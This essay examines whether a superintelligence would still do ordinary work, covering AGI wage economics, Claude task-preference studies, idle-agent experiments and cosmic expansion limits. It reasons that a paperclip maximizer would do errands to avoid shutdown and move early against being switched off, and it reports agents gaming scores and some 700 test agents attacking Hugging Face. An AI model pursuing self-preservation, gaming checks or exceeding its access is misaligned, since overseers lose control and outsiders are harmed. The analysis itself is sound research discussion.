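The economics blogger Noah Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, argues that ordinary work could still go to humans even if AI becomes better than people at every task. He describes a venture capitalist who types faster than his secretary but employs him anyway, because the investor's time is worth more spent on deals. AI has plenty of time but needs computing power, which people don't use.

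In Smith's main example, which he later reposted on Noahpinion, a gigaflop of computing power could provide a medical appointment worth $1,000, while a human doctor's appointment is worth only $200. But the same gigaflop could do $2,000 worth of electrical engineering, so using it for the appointment would waste $1,000. It makes more sense for the AI to do the engineering and the human to see the patient.

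This depends heavily on the $2,000 figure. Suppose computing power became so plentiful that the best other use of that gigaflop was worth only $900. A patient could rent the AI for $900 and come out $100 ahead, so a human doctor could charge at most $100 for an appointment worth $200 to the patient. If the other use was worth $800, she couldn't charge anything.

Smith replies that no amount of computing power will make comparative advantage irrelevant. More AI makes society richer, a richer society wants more from AI, and so the value of AI's best uses keeps rising. He may be right, but the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, according to another report that Epoch AI lists. If AI medicine and AI engineering both became 13 times cheaper, a gigaflop could do 13 times as much engineering. The opportunity cost of an appointment would stay at $2,000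 only if each extra piece of engineering was worth as much as the first.

In *We Won't be Missed*, the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) models the long-run effects of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as computers being able to do any valuable work given enough computing power. Some work, such as producing energy, is a bottleneck because the economy can't keep growing without more of it. Other work, such as crafts or hospitality, is pleasant but not essential for growth. In his model, computers end up doing all the bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people. They may never take over some of the non-essential work, because computing power is more useful elsewhere, such as in developing fusion power or defending against asteroids. Fortune's (2026) summary was that most of what people do for a living isn't important enough to bother replacing.

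People in Restrepo's model still earn wages, but in the long run nobody earns more than it would cost to replace them with computing power. If an hour of someone's work would take 5 units of computing power, and each unit could produce $8 of output elsewhere, that person can earn at most $40 an hour. In the basic model, the value of a unit settles at a constant, so wages stop growing while the economy keeps growing. This conflicts with Smith's view that AI's opportunity cost rises without limit. In another version of the model, AI does science and each unit of computing power produces more and more, so wages should rise too. In both versions, labor's share of total income shrinks towards zero.

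Automating ordinary work could take a long time. *Discussion* (Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian, 2025), a reply to Restrepo, cites an estimate that, for tasks computer vision can already do, employing people would remain cost-effective for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. The model prices Epoch reports are falling much faster than that, but the model is only part of the cost of automating a job. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) adds that moving around and handling objects may take far more computing power than mathematics. If so, physical tasks such as passing the butter could be among the last worth automating.

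### What happened to the horses

The economist Tyler Cowen raised the problem of horses in Marginal Revolution's *Does the theory of comparative advantage apply to horses?* (2012). Horses presumably had a comparative advantage in something after engines arrived, but that didn't keep them from being replaced. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* reports that the number of horses in the United States fell by 85% between 1910 and 1960.

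Smith's explanation is that stables took up city land and caring for horses took up people's time, and the land and time had become more profitable in other uses. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, a forum post, adds that horses never agreed to trade with anyone and couldn't opt out. If Freedonia offers Sylvania a bad price, Sylvania can opt out by going back to working 50 hours and feeding itself. Ricardo's result compares trade with that alternative, so it assumes that Sylvania will still exist and have its own land.

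It also doesn't guarantee anyone a living. A Sylvanian who works ten hours makes ten hotdogs, and Freedonia will never pay more than 22.5 buns for them. If the rent on her home and field is 25 buns a day, she can't live on her wages, even though making hotdogs is still the best work she can find.

Matthew Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, turns this into a forecast. He uses a standard formula for total output,

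Y = A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ × Wᶜ

where *L* is labor, *K* is capital such as factories, *W* is land, and *A* measures technology. The exponents add up to 1. If AGI can do any job, then running more copies increases *L*, and the copies can build more *K*, but nobody can make more land. Suppose *c* is 0.1, and labor and capital both grow a thousandfold. The wage is then multiplied by 1000⁻⁰·¹, which is about one half. Better technology could cancel this out, since doubling *A* would bring the wage back to where it started. Barnett expects that to happen for a while, but he thinks technology must eventually approach physical limits, while AGIs can go on multiplying.

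When human wages fall too low to live on, people die or have fewer children, and the shortage of workers pushes wages back up. With AGI, the lower limit on wages would be the cost of running an AI worker, which might be far less than a person needs to spend on food. In the article for Epoch AI, Barnett guesses a 1 in 3 chance that wages fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. These are personal guesses rather than results of the formula.

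Restrepo is more hopeful about workers as a group. He argues that they can't end up earning less in total than before AGI, since a group of them could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what they used to. This is Sylvania's option of going it alone. He accepts that the argument fails if the zone has to compete with AI for something else that is scarce, though he expects AGI to help increase the supply of land and energy. Thompson and colleagues consider the benefit to workers "much less assured". They point out that wages have fallen when automation took over workers' most expert tasks. Restrepo also assumes that workers would be paid what their work adds to output, but Thompson and colleagues worry that the owners of AI could gain overwhelming political power, and that workers might then not be paid that much.

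In 1966 the economist Wassily Leontief used the example of horses, which engines had replaced, to warn about what machines would do to workers. Rising unemployment seemed to support his warning for a while, but the rise ended in the early 1980s. In *What About The Horses?*, Maxwell Tabarrok (2025) defends the optimism of his earlier essay, *AGI will not make labor worthless*. He argues that people and AIs, unlike horses and engines, aren't perfect substitutes, and that people can use new technology to become more productive. People also own the AIs, and will spend some of the profits on things that other people make. The first two reasons explain well why Leontief was wrong about workers in his century, but they would be weaker grounds for optimism if a machine could do every job, including the new ones.

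Ownership might matter more than wages. *Life after work* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), a post on the blog of the automation company Mechanize, argues that most people could become much better off even if their wages collapsed, because they would have income from investments and other sources. That requires people to have such income and to keep control of what they own. Smith notes that his own argument assumes humans own the AI, which might stop being true.

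A superintelligence that answered to nobody might not need to trade at all. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* points out that there is no need to pay people for what you can force them to produce, or for land or sunlight you can take. People might not be worth hiring anyway. *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, by Benzell and Fradkin, describes a common comparison in which we are to AGI as ants are to us. Some people who use it argue that even the ants would be worth trading with, because AGI has opportunity costs. A commenter on the horses post instead compares human workers to a toddler who volunteers to make dinner from $77 worth of ingredients. The parent has better things to do than cook, but supervising the toddler and throwing away the result would take longer than cooking.

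*Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, from If Anyone Builds It, says that teams of humans and AIs now play chess worse than an AI alone, and that doctors who use AI to diagnose patients often do worse than the AI by itself. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) says people still have a role in checking AI's work, because unchecked work can create liability, but it describes the human advantage as precarious. This checking is valuable to people who want to know whether they can trust the AI, but a superintelligence with its own goals might not want it.

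### When an errand is the best use of its time

In the discussion so far, the superintelligence has always had something more valuable to do than errands, but what counts as valuable depends on its goals. *If Anyone Builds It* recommends asking what the AI wants and whether a given outcome is the best way for it to get that. For some goals, doing ordinary work can be the best way.

A superintelligence might have serving people as its final goal. If it wants to carry out its user's requests, then passing her the butter is the best thing it can do when she asks for it, and an hour of fusion research would be a waste unless she had asked for that too. A system that wanted to do as much good as possible might behave differently. While people were dying of malaria, it could reasonably refuse to pass the butter and work on a cure instead. The hope that a superintelligence would be too busy for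 errands therefore fits a benevolent system fairly well. Even so, such a system would probably pass the butter once more computing power no longer brought the cure any closer.

A system that doesn't care about people can also have reasons to do ordinary work for them. Suppose a paperclip maximizer rents its computers and earns money by preparing tax returns. If an hour of computing costs $2 and brings in $5, each hour of work pays for two and a half more hours of computing. The system can spend some of those hours designing paperclip factories and the rest preparing more tax returns. Preparing tax returns doesn't make paperclips directly, but for a while it may be the quickest way to get more of them.

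Doing errands can also make developers trust the system more. As Yudkowsky points out, companies replace systems that refuse to work, and a paperclip maximizer can't make paperclips once it has been replaced. Suppose an errand takes one hour of computing, and the system expects another million hours if its developers keep it running. If refusing would raise the chance of a shutdown by one in 100,000, it would save the system one hour but lose it ten on average, so the system should do the errand well.

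These reasons hold only while people control something the system needs. If it could build its own chips and nobody could switch it off, preparing tax returns would be a slow way to get computing power, and a good reputation with its developers would be of little use.

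## What present AI systems do when they can choose

Since 2025, several research groups have given language models a choice of tasks and observed which ones they pick. Nobody can run this experiment on a superintelligence, so these studies are the closest thing we have to direct evidence on whether AI systems treat some work as beneath them.

### Choosing between tasks

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025, reports what the model can do and what risks it poses. For the card, Anthropic gave the model pairs of tasks and told it to complete whichever it preferred. The tasks varied in difficulty, topic, type of work and likely effect on the world. Some gave the model a free choice ("Do anything you like"), and others let it opt out ("Do nothing"). Over 75 rounds, a task gained points when the model chose it and lost points when the model chose the other task, much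 as in chess ratings. The model would generally rather skip a task that scored below the average opt-out.

Harm made by far the biggest difference to Opus 4's preferences. Of the harmful tasks, 87.2% scored below opting out, compared with 7.9% of the tasks with a positive impact. Opus 4 also preferred free-choice tasks to ones with set instructions. It showed a weak preference for easy tasks, which we would expect it to avoid if it considered ordinary work beneath it.

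Across the whole set of tasks, the model had no consistent preference for any topic or type of work. The top-rated tasks that Anthropic lists include writing a time traveler's monologue and inventing a whimsical deep-sea creature, which may suggest a preference for creative work, but the list is only a sample and also includes a guide to building a cheap water filter.

The model gave a different impression when asked. Eleos AI Research, a group that studies the welfare of AI systems, interviewed Opus 4 for the same card, and the model speculated that "repetitive low-value tasks" were among the things most likely to make it worse off. But Eleos also found that simple changes in wording could make the model insist that it was a person, or largely dismiss the idea that it had any welfare. Anthropic warns that it trained the model to help users, not to report accurately on its own internal states.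 The remark about repetitive tasks could easily echo what people write about their jobs.

Anthropic ran a larger test on Claude Mythos Preview, a much more capable model from 2026. According to *Task Preferences*, an online summary of the results, the company used 3,600 synthetic tasks. Across all the models tested, a task's helpfulness, harmlessness and difficulty best predicted whether a model would choose it. Mythos Preview's choices correlated with difficulty more than any other model's did, and it was the first model to show a statistically significant preference for tasks that gave it more autonomy. *Claude Mythos Preview*, from the same summary, lists high-stakes ethical dilemmas, AI introspection and inventing fictional worlds among the model's favorites.

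These results offer some support for the view that a superintelligence would have better things to do, since a more capable model leaned towards harder and more absorbing work. But Eleos's tests, which Anthropic describes in the Mythos Preview card, are evidence against this view. The model's stated preferences were fairly consistent, but among harmless tasks they only weakly predicted its choices. It said it preferred creative and complex tasks, yet it didn't choose them over concrete and simple ones. Eleos worked with two intermediate versions of the model, which may explain some of the difference. Even so, a preference that shows up in one test and not in another is probably too weak to make a system refuse its work.

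Eleos did find one dull task that Mythos Preview would often skip: writing "corporate positivity-speak". The model wrote it without protest when told to, but declined many of these requests when told that the user didn't care whether the task got done. It still did other mundane tasks in that case. It may have had something like a distaste for the work, but the user's wishes outweighed it.

The card also describes what happened when someone asked Mythos Preview a simple question and the tool it needed returned no output. The model tried 847 times, using increasingly exotic workarounds, then drafted and redrafted an apology. Anthropic found that internal activity associated with frustration and desperation rose during the attempts. We don't know whether the model felt anything, but it kept trying long after most people would have moved on to something else.

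Later system cards don't show a growing contempt for small tasks either. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports a stronger preference for creative and narrative tasks than Claude Opus 4.8 had. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reports no aversion to tasks that users requested coldly or contemptuously. Anthropic later judged the welfare of Claude Mythos 5.1 broadly similar to that of earlier models.

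All of these models come from Anthropic, which deliberately shapes their character. Eleos found that Mythos Preview's behavior and its beliefs about itself closely matched a section of Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes what it wants Claude to be like. Preferences that come from training can still be real, since people also get many of their tastes from their upbringing. But these preferences are poor evidence that intelligence by itself leads a mind to worthwhile activities, because a company could presumably train a model to love filing instead.

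### Two copies in conversation

Anthropic also connected two copies of Opus 4 and gave them minimal instructions, such as "You have complete freedom". In 90–100% of the conversations, the copies soon began discussing consciousness and the nature of their own existence, then thanked each other profusely. By 30 turns, most of the conversations had turned to cosmic unity or collective consciousness, often with Sanskrit, emojis, or silence represented by empty space. One conversation contained 2,725 spiral emojis. Across 200 conversations of 30 turns each, the word "consciousness" appeared in every one, about 96 times on average.

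Anthropic calls this a "spiritual bliss" attractor state, meaning a state the conversations kept drifting towards, and says it emerged without intentional training. In *Claude Finds God*, an interview in Asterisk, a researcher who had set up such conversations recalls being startled that they all followed nearly the same path.

When Anthropic let the copies end the conversation whenever they liked, they stopped after about seven turns. By then they had usually discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but hadn't reached the bliss. That seems odd if bliss was what they wanted most, although they may not have known it was coming. The copies behaved a little like Lem's Golem XIV, but their early exit makes this weaker evidence that great minds prefer contemplation to errands.

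Feedback between the copies probably explains much of the drift. A model trained to be warm and agreeable will tend to match the tone of the last message and go slightly further. If every message were 10% more effusive than the one before, the conversation would be about 17 times as effusive after 30 messages. A tendency that hardly matters when the model talks to a person could therefore dominate when it talks to itself.

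The choice of topic isn't very surprising either. Models learn from a great deal of fiction and philosophy in which machines wonder whether they are conscious, and two AIs that can talk about anything are in that kind of scene. A model trained mainly on other subjects might have drifted towards a different topic.

### Agents with free time

The drift towards philosophy also varies between developers' models. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, tested six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google three times each. The agents had no task. They worked in ten cycles, ending each with a note that became the starting point for the next. They could store memories and message a human operator, but couldn't act on the outside world.

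Szeider sorted the 18 runs into three patterns. In seven, the agent gave itself a project and worked through it. In four, it ran experiments on its own thinking, and in the other seven it philosophized about its own nature.

One agent, running on OpenAI's o3, chose to study how ants find their way. Real ants mark good routes with chemicals, and programmers have copied the method to solve routing problems. The agent proposed adding a chemical that would mark bad routes, worked out some of the mathematics, and wrote a program to test the idea. It couldn't run the program, so it traced through the steps without running them and found four bugs.

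An agent running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted the first thing it would do in its next cycle, got it wrong, and decided that the failure was fascinating. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.1 began with the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle about whether a ship is still the same after every plank has been replaced, and concluded that its own identity was more like a jazz improvisation.

All six runs with o3 and GPT-5 produced projects, and all three runs with Opus 4.1 produced philosophy. xAI's Grok 4 showed each of the three patterns once. The models' choices depended largely on which company had trained them, which suggests that training matters more than any shared insight into what is worth doing. If greater intelligence led minds to one obviously worthwhile activity, we would expect the strongest models to have more in common.

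Szeider ran each model only three times, with settings that kept the randomness of most models' output low, so the similarity between runs is weaker evidence than it looks. The instructions may also have influenced the results. Szeider told the agents that they were designed for "continuous exploration" and had to choose for themselves what to explore, and ended with "Enjoy!" Doing nothing, or computing pi for ten cycles, would not really have counted as exploring.

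None of the agents asked for more abilities, complained about its tools or tried to keep running after its session. This is mildly reassuring about present models, but ten cycles is a short time, and an agent that can only write notes and messages has few ways to seize anything. Szeider thinks training on human text explains the behavior better than self-awareness does.

### Whether the choices form a system

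A model's choices are stronger evidence that it has values if they are consistent enough for us to predict new ones. Choosing a poem over a virus once or twice isn't enough. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested the consistency of 23 language models' choices using 500 imaginary outcomes, including receiving a kayak, becoming a fry cook at McDonald's and a 10% fall in global poverty. They showed a model two outcomes at a time, asked which it preferred, and swapped the order to check whether that changed its choice.

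They then gave each outcome *x* an average utility μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*), which measures how much the model's valuation of it fluctuates. The probability that the model prefers *x* to *y* is

P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For example, suppose a fall in poverty has an average utility of 2, the kayak has an average of 1, and both have a variance of 0.5. The formula then gives Φ(1), so the model should choose the fall in poverty about 84% of the time.

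Larger models were more coherent in that the formula fitted them better and they were less likely to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sampled sets of three options formed such a cycle. The rankings of the two models the team checked most closely, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, stayed much the same when the team translated the questions, reworded them or put them after long stretches of computer code. These rankings were much steadier than Opus 4's statements to Eleos about its own nature.

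Mazeika and colleagues also asked models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with their highest measured utility more than 60% of the time. This is a substantial link between the utility ranking and what the models wrote, but stating a choice is very different from acting on it.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, dispute the idea that each model has a single ranking plus some noise. They asked seven models to compare city populations, the half-lives of isotopes, jokes, and people whom a runaway car might hit. One model, GPT-OSS 20B, would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

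Several consistent rankings can produce an inconsistent result when they are mixed. Suppose a model uses one of three rankings at random each time it answers:

- A, then B, then C
- B, then C, then A
- C, then A, then B

Suppose a language model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each two times out of three. If its choices came from a single ranking with the usual kind of random noise, it would have to prefer A to C at least two times out of three. Chawla and colleagues found more violations of this rule than noise could explain in nearly all of their tests, including when they kept the wording and order of the questions fixed. They suggest thinking of a language model as a "parliament of thoughts", in which different perspectives learned from different people take turns answering.

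If this is right, a model may have no settled view about which tasks are worthwhile. It could treat a chore as pointless in one conversation and noble in the next. But some of the extra rankings may reflect ignorance rather than values. It took almost five rankings to account for the answers one small model, OLMo 3 7B, gave about city populations, although cities have only one correct order by population. The models were also fairly small, which may have made them less consistent.

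In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked language models how much a person would pay for various things and found that no single utility function could faithfully summarize the answers. The models were judging somebody else's preferences, so this is only indirect evidence about whether they have preferences of their own.

The more serious criticism is that a consistent preference might not motivate a model to do anything. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first confirmed that seven models ranked outcomes consistently. The rankings correctly predicted about 94% of the choices the researchers had held back. They then asked the models to write competition entries, which were essays, translations, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures. If an entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome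 the model had ranked high or low.

A model that cared about these outcomes should have written better when doing so could win it one it preferred. Three AI judges, who didn't know what the sponsor had promised, compared the entries in 8,400 pairs. Leaving out ties, the entry with the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could have written better, because when Zhou and Ackerman urged them to try hard, their entries won 76.8% of the time.

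This is good evidence against assuming that a model will work for whatever it ranks highly. It is weaker evidence that the rankings reflect no real preferences. Three of the four groups of outcomes involved saving lives, so even a low-ranked outcome was usually a good cause. A charity worker who would rather save elephants than frogs might still write her best appeal for the frogs.

The models' behavior did change when winning would fund something harmful. Excluding outright refusals, those entries won only 40.5% of the time against entries with no sponsor. This fits the results for Opus 4, where harm mattered far more than difficulty. Companies train their models hard to avoid causing harm, so it makes sense that this preference affects what the models do, while their unintended rankings of countries or animals have little effect on their essays.

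A superintelligence's preferences might guide its actions more strongly than those of present models do. Developers increasingly train AI agents to pursue goals over long periods, and an agent whose preferences didn't guide its behavior would be bad at this. We can't tell from present models what a superintelligence would prefer. The trend that Mazeika and colleagues found suggests only that its preferences might be more consistent, which doesn't rule out a trivial goal such as making paperclips.

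### Doing damage for a good score

AI agents can cause destruction without preferring it. In June 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them, or to appear to. METR was not aware of agents taking egregious actions to gain long-term power, except in artificial scenarios. The agents seem to have been trying to complete the tasks, or at least to get credit for them.

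A much more serious case followed in July, when many of the agents OpenAI was testing on their hacking skills joined in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports METR's August findings that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged messages, and that 700 had taken part in the attack. They were apparently trying to understand how the test scored them.

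METR had to infer that motive from the agents' transcripts, and noze reports that 7% of the transcripts examined were spoofed, so the explanation may be incomplete. The test was also about hacking, which made an attack a more natural idea than it would have been for an agent sorting mail. But nobody had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face. They took a drastic step toward an ordinary goal, like Häggström's Go player, which robs a bank to win its next game.

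More capable agents might need such methods less often, because they could get a good score by doing the task. They would also be better at breaking into systems and hiding it.

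## How far its actions could reach

The agents that attacked Hugging Face could harm only the computers they could connect to. A superintelligence that controlled factories and spacecraft could affect far more, and writers on the subject often discuss effects on whole galaxies. Its reach would still be limited, because as far as we know nothing travels faster than light, and the universe is expanding.

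### The affectable universe

In *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), the philosopher Toby Ord defines the "affectable universe" as the part of the universe that something leaving Earth now could ever reach or influence. It is currently a sphere around us with a radius of 16.5 billion light-years.

A beam of light that leaves Earth today will never reach a galaxy that is now more than 16.5 billion light-years away, because the distances between most galaxies are growing at an accelerating rate. In the long run, these distances will double about every 12 billion years. Ord compares the galaxies to marks on a rubber band that somebody stretches faster and faster. An ant walking along the band could get to the nearest marks but would never reach the distant ones. Gravity holds our Local Group of 55 galaxies together, so those galaxies will stay within reach.

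We can see much farther than we can travel, because the oldest light arriving now set out when the universe was young and everything was closer together. The observable universe has a radius of 46.4 billion light-years, while the affectable universe has a radius of 16.5 billion. Volume grows with the cube of the radius, so the affectable universe fills only about 4.5% of the observable universe, and more than 95% of the galaxies in the observable universe are already out of reach. Ord estimates that about 20 billion galaxies are still within reach, with between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars.

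About three more galaxies slip away each year. As a share of the total, this is tiny for a very long time:

| Delay before setting out | Share of reachable galaxies lost |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 part in 5 billion |
| 1 million years | 0.02% |
| 100 million years | 2% |
| 1 billion years | 20% |
| 10 billion years | 80% |
| 150 billion years | All but the Local Group |

Speed matters much more than starting early. A spacecraft that averages 10% of the speed of light can travel a tenth as far as light can, so it can reach only a thousandth of the volume.

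These figures assume that dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion, keeps a constant density, which Ord says isn't settled. If the expansion stopped accelerating, there might be no fixed limit on how many galaxies a traveler could reach. If the acceleration became strong enough, the expansion would eventually tear apart galaxies, planets and even atoms.

### Taking Mercury apart

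Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, ask whether anyone could actually get to these galaxies. They were interested in why we see no aliens, but their calculations apply just as well to a superintelligence. Their plan starts by surrounding the Sun with a swarm of solar collectors, using Mercury as the raw material. They make five assumptions:

- The collectors turn a third of the sunlight that reaches them into usable power.
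- The first power source is one square kilometer of solar panels on Mercury.
- A tenth of the power goes into throwing material off the planet.
- Turning the material into collectors and placing them in orbit takes five years.
- Half of Mercury's material is suitable.

Each new collector provides power for digging up more of Mercury, so the work speeds up. On these figures, the first square kilometer of collectors could power the lifting of enough material in five years to make about 670 square kilometers of them. If every five-year round multiplied the area by 670, six rounds would produce about 9 × 10¹⁶ square kilometers, more than twice the area of a sphere around the Sun at Mercury's distance. In Armstrong and Sandberg's fuller model, dismantling Mercury takes 31 years, and most of the planet is dismantled in the last four.

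The collectors would then power the launch of probes. Each carries a 30-gram machine that can build copies of itself, along with a rocket for slowing down when it arrives. Armstrong and Sandberg compare three kinds of rocket:

| Rocket | Speed (share of light speed) | Mass at launch | Galaxies in reach | Time to collect the launch energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 35 tons | 116 million | 30 minutes |
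| Fusion | 80% | 15 tons | 762 million | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours |

The counts are lower than Ord's partly because they include only bright galaxies. On arrival in a galaxy, the machine would find an asteroid or planet, build more collectors, and send probes to the galaxy's other stars.

Some of the assumptions hardly matter. If each round on Mercury took 50 years instead of five, the job would still take at most about three centuries. If the machine weighed 500 tons instead of 30 grams, collecting the launch energy would take about 750 to 11,400 years, which is still very little compared with the journey.

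The whole plan could also fail if other assumptions are wrong. It needs machines that can run a mining industry and reproduce without help, and Armstrong and Sandberg assume that people will eventually automate any task they can perform. To defend the probe's small size, they point out that an acorn weighing as little as a gram can grow into a tree that makes more acorns. But an acorn has soil, air and water, and it doesn't have to work after billions of years in space. They consider their estimates of rocket efficiency and intergalactic dust the weakest part of the design. If there were ten times as many large dust particles, getting beyond the Local Group would become "problematic".

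A superintelligence might find a better design, or discover that no design works. Even if it could never leave the Milky Way, it would have about 250 billion stars to use.

### Whether it would hurry

A paperclip maximizer would want as many of these galaxies as it could get, but Ord points out that delaying its probes would be worthwhile if that improved the chance of success by even a tiny amount. If another year of testing raised that chance by one in a million, the maximizer would gain 5,000 times as much as it lost to the expansion of the universe. It could spend thousands of years on its probes if that made them a little more reliable.

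Rivals would give a superintelligence a stronger reason to act early than the gradual loss of reachable galaxies. If each year of waiting brought a one in a thousand chance that people would switch it off or build a competitor, the expected loss would be 5 million times greater than the yearly loss of galaxies. It would probably protect itself and secure a supply of energy before trying to reach distant galaxies.

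Armstrong and Sandberg give several reasons why an advanced civilization would expand even if most of its members didn't want to. Some group might set out on its own, perhaps to escape the others, and a group that left fast enough could never be caught. The main civilization might therefore send "police probes" everywhere first, even if it had no other use for the universe. It might also spread out so that no single disaster could destroy it.

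The argument about breakaway groups is weaker for a single superintelligence without factions. The worry about outsiders still applies, even if its goal is satiable. A machine that wanted only to keep its million paperclips safe might send probes to police other galaxies in case something there threatened the paperclips. But any probe that can copy itself could become a rival, so a cautious machine might decide that sending probes was the bigger risk.

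### Whether it would wait for a colder universe

A superintelligence might also gather resources and then leave them almost unused for a trillion years. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, call this aestivation, the word for sleeping through a hot summer. They suggest that we see no aliens because they are waiting for the universe to cool.

Their argument relies on Landauer's principle, which says that erasing one bit of information uses at least

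E = kT ln 2

of energy, where *T* is the temperature and *k* is a constant. Computers can avoid erasing bits in much of their work, but they have to do it when they correct errors. The radiation that fills space is now at about 3 degrees above absolute zero. In about 1.4 trillion years it will reach a minimum of roughly 3 × 10⁻³⁰ degrees, so the same energy would erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits. The mass of the Earth, converted to energy then, could power more computation than the whole observable universe could now.

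This would matter a great deal to a superintelligence that wanted to compute as many digits of pi as possible. It might seize a cluster of galaxies, leave a few machines on guard, and switch almost everything else off. The gain would probably be smaller than 10³⁰, because below about 10⁻⁸ degrees quantum effects would cause more errors than heat, and further cooling would help much less. Space will reach that temperature in around 270 billion years, and waiting until then would still multiply the number of possible erasures by about 300 million.

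Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, argue that most of this gain is an illusion. Erasing a bit moves disorder somewhere else rather than destroying it. The universe has many places to put that disorder, but the original argument assumes it has to go into the background radiation, where the temperature of space determines how much energy erasing a bit takes.

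Suppose a civilization has a hot tank and a cold tank. It can run an engine on the heat flowing between them, use the engine to erase bits, and put the disorder into the cold tank. It can do this until both tanks are at the same temperature. The number of bits it can erase depends on the initial difference between the tanks, not on the temperature of outer space. Today's universe has a vast supply of such differences, such as those between hot stars and cold planets. Bennett and colleagues conclude that until a civilization controls all the matter it can reach and has used up all these differences, it has no reason to wait.

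They say the same of projects that move matter, such as "galactic-scale art projects". Making paperclips is such a project, so a paperclip maximizer would also have no reason to sleep first.

Sandberg confirmed that they had summarized his argument fairly. Their reply seems convincing within the simple model they use, but they admit that a more realistic model of the expanding universe might undermine both his argument and theirs.

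The two sides disagree about when to use resources, but both give a reason to take them early. Sandberg and colleagues expect a civilization to expand before it sleeps. Bennett and colleagues think the cooling of space is an extra reason to take control of matter, even matter that would otherwise be useless. A system whose goal needed only a limited amount of computation could stay at home and wait, although Sandberg and colleagues consider this risky if more expansive civilizations exist.

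### Whether one goal could last that long

Even at the speed of light, probes would take about 30 billion years to reach half of the galaxies in the affectable universe. A goal can shape those galaxies only if something still pursues it when the probes arrive, and no human institution has lasted even a millionth of that time.

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that artificial general intelligence could make such persistence possible. Lock-in means that a goal or institution keeps control of the future for a very long time. It requires a record of the goal that doesn't decay, agents that carry it out competently, and protection from disruption. Past regimes lacked at least one of these, because leaders aged and died, foreign powers intervened, or technology and society changed in ways that favored new values. An AI needn't age, and its operators can restore it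 from a backup. A forum summary, *AGI and lock in*, says that institutions built on AGI could competently pursue a wide variety of goals for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

Preserving the record of its goal looks like the easiest part. Suppose a system keeps 11 copies of the goal, each with a 1% chance of corruption in any year, and repairs any copy that disagrees with the majority. It loses the goal only if at least six copies fail in the same year, and the chance of that is about one in 2 billion per year. With 101 copies, it could almost certainly go a trillion years without losing the goal.

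This works only if the copies fail independently. They would all share any flaw in the original design, and any weakness to an argument that leads the system to reinterpret its goal. A system trying to preserve its goal would have a reason to prevent such changes, but it may not know how. Goals could also drift gradually. A change of 10⁻¹² a year would be enough to transform them over a trillion years, and nobody knows how to show that an AI's goals are more stable than that. In a LessWrong post, SC2_Alexandros (2025) also argues that goals would drift too much, but uses a rate of 10⁻¹⁵ a year, which would change them by only 0.1% over that time.

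If a superintelligence sent copies of itself to 4 billion galaxies and one in a million went wrong, it would face hostile copies in about 4,000 galaxies. However, Armstrong and Sandberg note that probes traveling directly from the home star need only about two generations to settle everything, which leaves few chances for errors to build up from copy to copy. After about 150 billion years, the expansion of space would also cut the groups of galaxies off from one another, so a rebellion in one group could not spread to the others, and nobody outside the group could correct it.

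A more general reason for doubt is that most attempts to shape the distant future wear off, as later people undo them or forget why they mattered. For a regime to have an even chance of lasting a million years, its yearly risk of collapse has to stay below about one in 1.4 million, or one in 1.4 trillion for a trillion years. Finnveden and colleagues can answer that AI would remove many of the causes of past collapses. That makes very long lock-in more plausible than we would judge from history alone, but a system unlike any we have seen may collapse for new reasons.

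Rival powers could also prevent lock-in from starting. In a recent conversation published by Forethought, a research organization, Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discuss whether the United States could use a lead in rockets to shut its rivals out of space, and how those rivals might fight back. SpaceX could give the United States about 99% of the world's launch capacity once the company's Starship rocket is flying. Even that lead might not give it complete control, because a few fast probes could carry a rival's goals beyond anyone's reach.

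The goal that prevails could be a human's rather than an AI's. *Here Are The Pathways*, a forum post, describes how someone might use AI to seize power, for example through "secret loyalties", meaning hidden objectives that make AI systems serve a particular person or group. It also mentions that developers might successfully align AI to bad values. A human's goal could also be trivial, such as a dictator's wish for a statue of himself in every galaxy.

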